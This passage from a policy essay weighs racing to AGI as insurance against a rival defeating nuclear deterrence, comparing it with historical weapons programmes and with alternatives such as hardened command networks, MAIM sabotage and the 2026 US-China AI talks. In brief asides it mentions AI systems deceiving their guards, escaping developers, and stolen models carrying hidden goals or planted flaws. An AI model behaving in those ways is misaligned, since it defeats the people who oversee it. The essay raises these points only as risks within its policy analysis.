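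The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and soon deployed them on missiles much larger than the American ones. It had about 300 of the largest type, each carrying up to ten warheads, which was enough to aim roughly three warheads at every Minuteman silo. By the end of the decade many people in Washington feared for the silos, although American submarines could still have retaliated. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States began deploying MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would be like.

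The two countries discussed a ban in 1970, and the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a mutual freeze. The United States wanted inspectors at missile sites, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, and the Americans saw no way to verify such a ban. As with the hydrogen bomb, a ban would have been easiest to agree on before anyone had tested the weapon, because satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

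Supporters of the programme have a good argument for developing MIRVs. The interceptors around Moscow were real, nobody in 1965 could know that there would be so few, and a country that waited to find out might have been years late in responding. MIRVs may even have helped to produce the treaty by making a national missile defence look hopeless. The argument for installing hundreds of them after the treaty had removed most of the danger is much weaker, because the United States could have kept the design ready in case the Soviet Union withdrew.

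### Why the programmes kept going

Building a weapon as insurance against a threat can be reasonable even if the threat turns out not to exist. The effort to get the atomic bomb before Hitler was sensible given what the Allies knew in 1941, even though there was no German bomb. But this justification ends once a government learns that the threat is absent. American leaders learned that Germany had no bomb and, in a later case, that Soviet missile defences would stay small, and both times they continued with the weapon they had justified as insurance.

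Cost is part of the explanation. By late 1944 the United States had built the enormous plants that made material for the atomic bomb, so finishing the bomb would cost little compared with what had already been spent, and even a modest benefit seemed to justify it. Large programmes also acquire new purposes. The atomic bomb became a weapon to use against Japan, and MIRVs became a way to cover the air force's list of targets. The people who benefit from these new purposes remain interested in the programme after the original danger disappears.

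Hedgers also tended to judge the danger only by whether a rival could build the weapon. Strauss was right that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb, but almost certainly wrong that a late start would have left the United States at the Soviets' mercy. People who fear a Chinese lead in AGI could be making the same mistake if they infer that China could defeat American nuclear forces just because it could build AGI.

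All three programmes also provoked or hastened a response. The United States was not to blame for every Soviet weapon that followed, because Soviet scientists had ideas of their own and Stalin had his own reasons to want the bomb. But if American planners assumed that the Soviet Union would go on at the same pace whatever they did, they overestimated r, the amount by which racing reduces the chance of a rival's lead.

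### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

Three cases from one country are too few to show how often such fears prove false. In all three, the United States also chose to build the weapon, and restraint might look better or worse in cases where it held back. In 1969, for example, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them but secretly built a huge programme anyway. Even so, American security did not collapse, since nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

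York's reassurance may not carry over to AGI. A few months' lead on the hydrogen bomb made little difference because countries needed years to build enough bombs and aircraft, and because falling behind did not slow a country down. A lead in AI might grow by itself, and a finished system can be copied in hours. The General Advisory Committee could also point to a stock of atomic bombs that would work whatever the Soviet Union invented, whereas people fear AGI might stop existing weapons from working. Someone who expects a fast intelligence explosion can therefore accept York's account of 1950 and still want to race.

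The comparison also makes racing look safer than it is. Nuclear weapons can explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but they cannot copy themselves, deceive their guards or pursue goals of their own. None of these programmes therefore had a counterpart to c, the added risk of losing control of AI in the insurance calculation.

The builders of the atomic bomb spent most of the money and built most of the factories early, so finishing looked cheap even after the German threat had gone. With AGI, the chance of losing control is greatest near the end, when the systems are most capable. A government that carried on because it had already spent so much would therefore take on the largest part of the risk after its original reason for racing had disappeared.

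## Other ways to insure against the same danger

A government that thinks nuclear deterrence might fail against a rival with AGI could still decide that racing is the wrong precaution. It could instead protect its nuclear forces better, keep up with the leading country without trying to beat it, threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance, or negotiate limits on AI. For each option, it needs to know how much of the danger it would remove, how much it would cost, and whether it would frighten the rival.

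The insurance calculation helps compare racing with the alternatives. In the running example, with p at 10 per cent and a 30 per cent chance that the rival gains a large lead, the risk of domination without racing is 3 per cent. Racing cuts that risk by 2 percentage points, to 1 per cent.

Suppose the country first halves p by protecting its forces better. The risk falls to 1.5 per cent, and racing can then reduce it by only 1 more percentage point. Each precaution that works therefore lowers the amount of added danger worth accepting in order to race. A government that compares racing with doing nothing will overestimate the benefit of racing.

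### Protecting nuclear forces

In their 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy proposed some "no-regrets moves", steps that make sense whether AI progress is fast or slow. They want governments to check nuclear systems for weaknesses, tone down talk of racing, keep lines of communication with rivals open, put more effort into arms control and bring AI experts into nuclear policy. Winter-Levy said AI experts understand the new technology but not nuclear deterrence, while nuclear specialists do not always follow the latest advances in AI.

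A review of command networks addresses the part of the deterrent that is hardest to assess, and it helps against more than one enemy. A network that China's AI cannot enter is also harder to enter for Russia's AI or for an AI that has escaped from its developers. Beating China to AGI would not protect against an escaped AI and might make an escape more likely.

Repairs to a network would not stop a slow political takeover of the kind Amodei describes, and they would do little for allies that have no nuclear weapons. They also deter a rival only if it knows about them. If a navy secretly fixes a flaw, more of its submarines may survive a strike, but a rival that still believes the flaw exists may strike anyway. Extra submarines and random patrol routes avoid this problem because a rival can know about them and still be unable to find the boats.

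Extra warheads would alarm a rival much more than better software or quieter submarines, because the United States could aim them at Chinese silos. Winter-Levy warned that countries building up their forces to protect them are in effect running a nuclear arms race, with its expense and mistrust, and some of these measures also make accidents more likely.

With the illustrative p of 2 per cent for American forces, the starting risk is 0.6 per cent, and halving p removes 0.3 percentage points. Racing would then remove at most another 0.2 points. Both gains are small, but a network review barely raises the risk of war. It need not raise the risk of losing control of AI either, if the reviewers are careful about which AI systems they allow access to the network.

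### Staying close without coming first

A country may not need to win the race to AGI if it can avoid falling far behind. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that no threshold automatically gives supremacy to the country that reaches it a week early. Supremacy depends on the gap in ability, and he thinks China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. By the same reasoning, the United States would probably keep its power if it came a close second.

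Staying close in the race costs almost as much as winning it, since it takes the same kinds of chips, power stations and researchers. But it leaves the country more time for safety work. A country that is three months ahead can pause for at most three months if it insists on staying ahead, or six if it can safely fall three months behind.

A rival would also have less to fear from a country that was content with second place. But the country would find it hard to prove this was its aim, because preparing to come a close second looks much like preparing to win.

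How well this policy works depends on how easily a follower can catch up. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes two possibilities. Followers might copy breakthroughs quickly through spying, leaked models or distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). Or breakthroughs might depend on hardware, data and expertise that are much harder to reproduce. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so it would be better placed than China to catch up even if breakthroughs are hard to reproduce.

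CNAS advises the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This is a better plan for the United States than it would be for China, because the United States has more chips.

Preparing to steal China's model costs much less than a national race, but the theft might fail if China guards the model well, and a stolen model might have hidden goals or flaws planted by its makers. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to damage it, so China could mistake an attempted theft for the start of an attack.

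### Whether defence needs the strongest AI

Supporters of racing reply that defence may itself need AI as strong as the attacker's, as Amodei argues about cyberdefence and drones. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026).

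This reply is most convincing about hacking. Suppose a rival's AI finds a flaw in a command network in January, and the defender's AI, three months behind, finds it in April. The network is open to attack for those three months, plus the time it takes to fix the flaw.

A defender whose AI is as good as its rival's would probably find a flaw in its own software at least as early as the rival, because it can examine the software directly while the rival has to work from outside. That advantage might also make up for having AI that is slightly behind the rival's, though nobody knows how far behind it could be.

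So the reply supports keeping up with a rival, but it supports reaching AGI first only if a few months' lead would let the rival attack successfully before the defender caught up, or if a small lead would grow by itself.

Sullivan and Feldman think being first could matter even if rivals can easily copy breakthroughs. If superintelligence were possible and China were racing, they would probably want the United States to "race defensively", spending heavily on frontier AI while adding new protections with each advance. They reason that if a rival built superintelligence first, the United States would be vulnerable, however briefly. If progress compounded quickly, the rival would also start on the next advance sooner.

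A short period of vulnerability is more dangerous for power grids and banks than for a nuclear force. An attacker can do great harm by shutting down a few power stations, but a disarming strike has to stop nearly every weapon at once. Many ways of hiding nuclear weapons also don't require advanced AI.

In the running example, suppose that staying close halves the chance of a large Chinese lead, from 30 per cent to 15. Racing to win lowers it to 10 per cent, so with p at 0.1, it removes only half a percentage point more risk than staying close does. But if small leads grow quickly, staying close would hardly lower the chance at all, and nearly all of the 2-point reduction in risk from racing would still depend on winning.

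### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect great powers to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate them, and they want to make this predictable enough to discourage such projects.

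In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the idea. They mainly want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A state that saw a rival attempting this would object, then begin mild sabotage, and escalate if the rival carried on. Meanwhile, governments would discuss where the limits lay and develop ways to check on one another's projects.

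This sabotage would come before the harm, unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that was easier to verify.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), countries would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. This could prevent domination even if AGI were certain to defeat nuclear forces, and it would discourage the kind of research in which people are most likely to lose control of AI. But a country would have to leave its own projects open to sabotage and give up its own chance of dominance. It would also be threatening to attack a nuclear power, which makes MAIM the alternative most likely to start a war.

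Delaney divides the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, assuming the United States is in the lead. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, using anything from cyberattacks to high-altitude nuclear explosions that destroy electronics. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that the whole prediction is right.

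The same figures give a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). If one in twenty of those cases led to nuclear war, the risk would be about 0.8 percentage points. An American bid for superintelligence would carry this danger even if no government had adopted MAIM as its policy. Replying to critics who warn that poor intelligence could lead to needless attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja rightly say that any race creates this danger. But governments that had accepted sabotage as legitimate might be quicker to act on a mistake.

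Delaney doubts the first claim partly because even superintelligence might leave China with dozens of usable warheads. If Chinese leaders trust their nuclear forces, they have less reason to attack American datacentres, so the United States gains some safety when China protects its submarines and command networks.

Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. Let s be the chance that sabotage fails, V the value of winning and I the cost of trying. If halting is worth zero, trying is worth sV − I. If V is 20 times I, trying is better than halting whenever sabotage has more than a 5 per cent chance of failing.

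Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would help even against a rival that ignored the threat. The rival would have to spend money protecting its datacentres, leaving less for research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid an attack. If it still refused to negotiate after several rounds of mild sabotage, other states would know that it wanted dominance. This is a good case for using sabotage to slow a rival, but it means nuclear powers would attack one another's projects, perhaps repeatedly, which is much more dangerous than a threat that nobody has to carry out.

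It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Delaney notes that a country could add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem to justify sabotage. AI companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and outsiders might not notice when that research no longer needed people. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

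The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everybody would recognise a national blackout, whereas a government might need spies to learn that a rival's AI research no longer involved people, and might learn too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the remaining steps to superintelligence could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections those steps take months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits if they needed a wider margin.

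MAIM also conflicts with good security. Delaney suggests its supporters build datacentres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch one another's projects and stop them without missiles. But weaker security would also make models easier to steal, and a thief might be less careful with them than their owner.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

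Verified limits on AI would cover more of the danger than any other option. If neither country could gain a large lead in AI, their nuclear forces would not have to withstand the other side's lead, and both countries would have more time to make AI safe. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking compliance by verifying the location of chips and inspecting datacentres with the help of AI, though they describe this work as at an early stage.

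Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. According to CNAS, they discussed AI at their May meeting in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

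Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should also let the two countries share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

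In Shenzhen, the two presidents also joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

The US and China kept competing over chips even as their presidents met. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas datacentres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting with continuing disagreements over technology, and expects the presidents to meet again in Miami in December.

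These agreements mainly reduce the risk of misunderstanding. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network without permission, an alert channel might help Washington persuade Beijing that it was an accident. A firm promise to keep humans involved would also rule out some automatic launch systems, but not a disarming strike planned by AI and ordered by a president. None of the announcements limits how powerful an AI either country may build, or lets either country inspect the other's datacentres.

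Talks require little sacrifice and are unlikely to provoke anyone. Binding limits would require more, because both countries would have to wait longer for the benefits of better AI and accept some risk of secret cheating. Sullivan and Feldman, like Aschenbrenner, think the temptation to cheat would make an agreement fragile if superintelligence were possible and hard to copy. A lead would also be most dangerous in that case. An agreement might be easier to reach if everyone could copy breakthroughs quickly.

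The United States could also try to reassure China without a treaty. Delaney suggests that the rules for American AI models could forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without that ban. China would have less to fear from an American lead if it could trust the promise, but Delaney thinks Washington may be unwilling to restrict itself that much.

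### Planning for several futures

A government has to choose among these options without knowing how AI will develop. Sullivan and Feldman suggest planning around three uncertainties: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Together these give eight possible futures.

| Superintelligence? | Easy to catch up? | China racing? | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest for the United States |
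|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project and the strictest enforceable chip controls |
| Yes | No | No | Lead at a measured pace, with room for restraint |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "Race defensively" and build resilience |
| Yes | Yes | No | Weigh holding back against the risk that China races in secret |
| No | No | Yes | Invest steadily in research and spread AI through the economy |
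| No | No | No | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and public benefits |
| No | Yes | Yes | Keep pace with China and get American systems into use abroad |
| No | Yes | No | Treat AI much like earlier technologies and compete on adoption |

Sullivan and Feldman consider an emergency national programme in only one of their eight futures. If the three questions that define these futures were independent and each answer were equally likely, that future would have a one-in-eight chance. But they advise policymakers to prepare for unlikely futures too, by choosing the most likely one as a base case and then acting to reduce the harm from the worst outcomes in the others. This is also insurance reasoning, and it allows for racing as one of the precautions.

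Sullivan and Feldman also give policymakers three ways to test a proposed race, by asking whether a policy works in several futures, whether it can be reversed and whether it would do damage if the base case turned out to be wrong. Checking nuclear networks does well on all three. A race does worse, because the United States could not easily persuade China to slow down after provoking it to speed up. If the world is now in the second row of the table, an American race could move it to the first.

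RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, by Matan Chorev and Joel Predd, makes a similar case for planning ahead. They argue that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, so national security leaders should prepare for disruptive change whether or not they expect it. They write that some measures that seem unnecessary now will look urgent with hindsight. They also want to improve American competitiveness, so their advice does not rule out trying to lead in AI.

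*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions for benefiting from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives as they live alongside it, and competing states must remain stable enough to make that possible. By this standard, a country could win the race and still fail if it lost control of its AI or started a war on the way.

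The most developed plan of this kind is *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller of RAND. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, and avoid disaster on the way to AGI, while keeping as many options as possible open for afterwards. They do not aim to win the race or to slow AI down.

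Planning costs much less than racing, but it works only if a government notices in time which future it is in. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch how fast AI is progressing, how quickly others copy new abilities, and whether Chinese investment shifts. If an intelligence explosion took several years, a government that saw these signs could have enough time to change its strategy, but if it took a few weeks, the government would have to rely on whatever protections it had already built.
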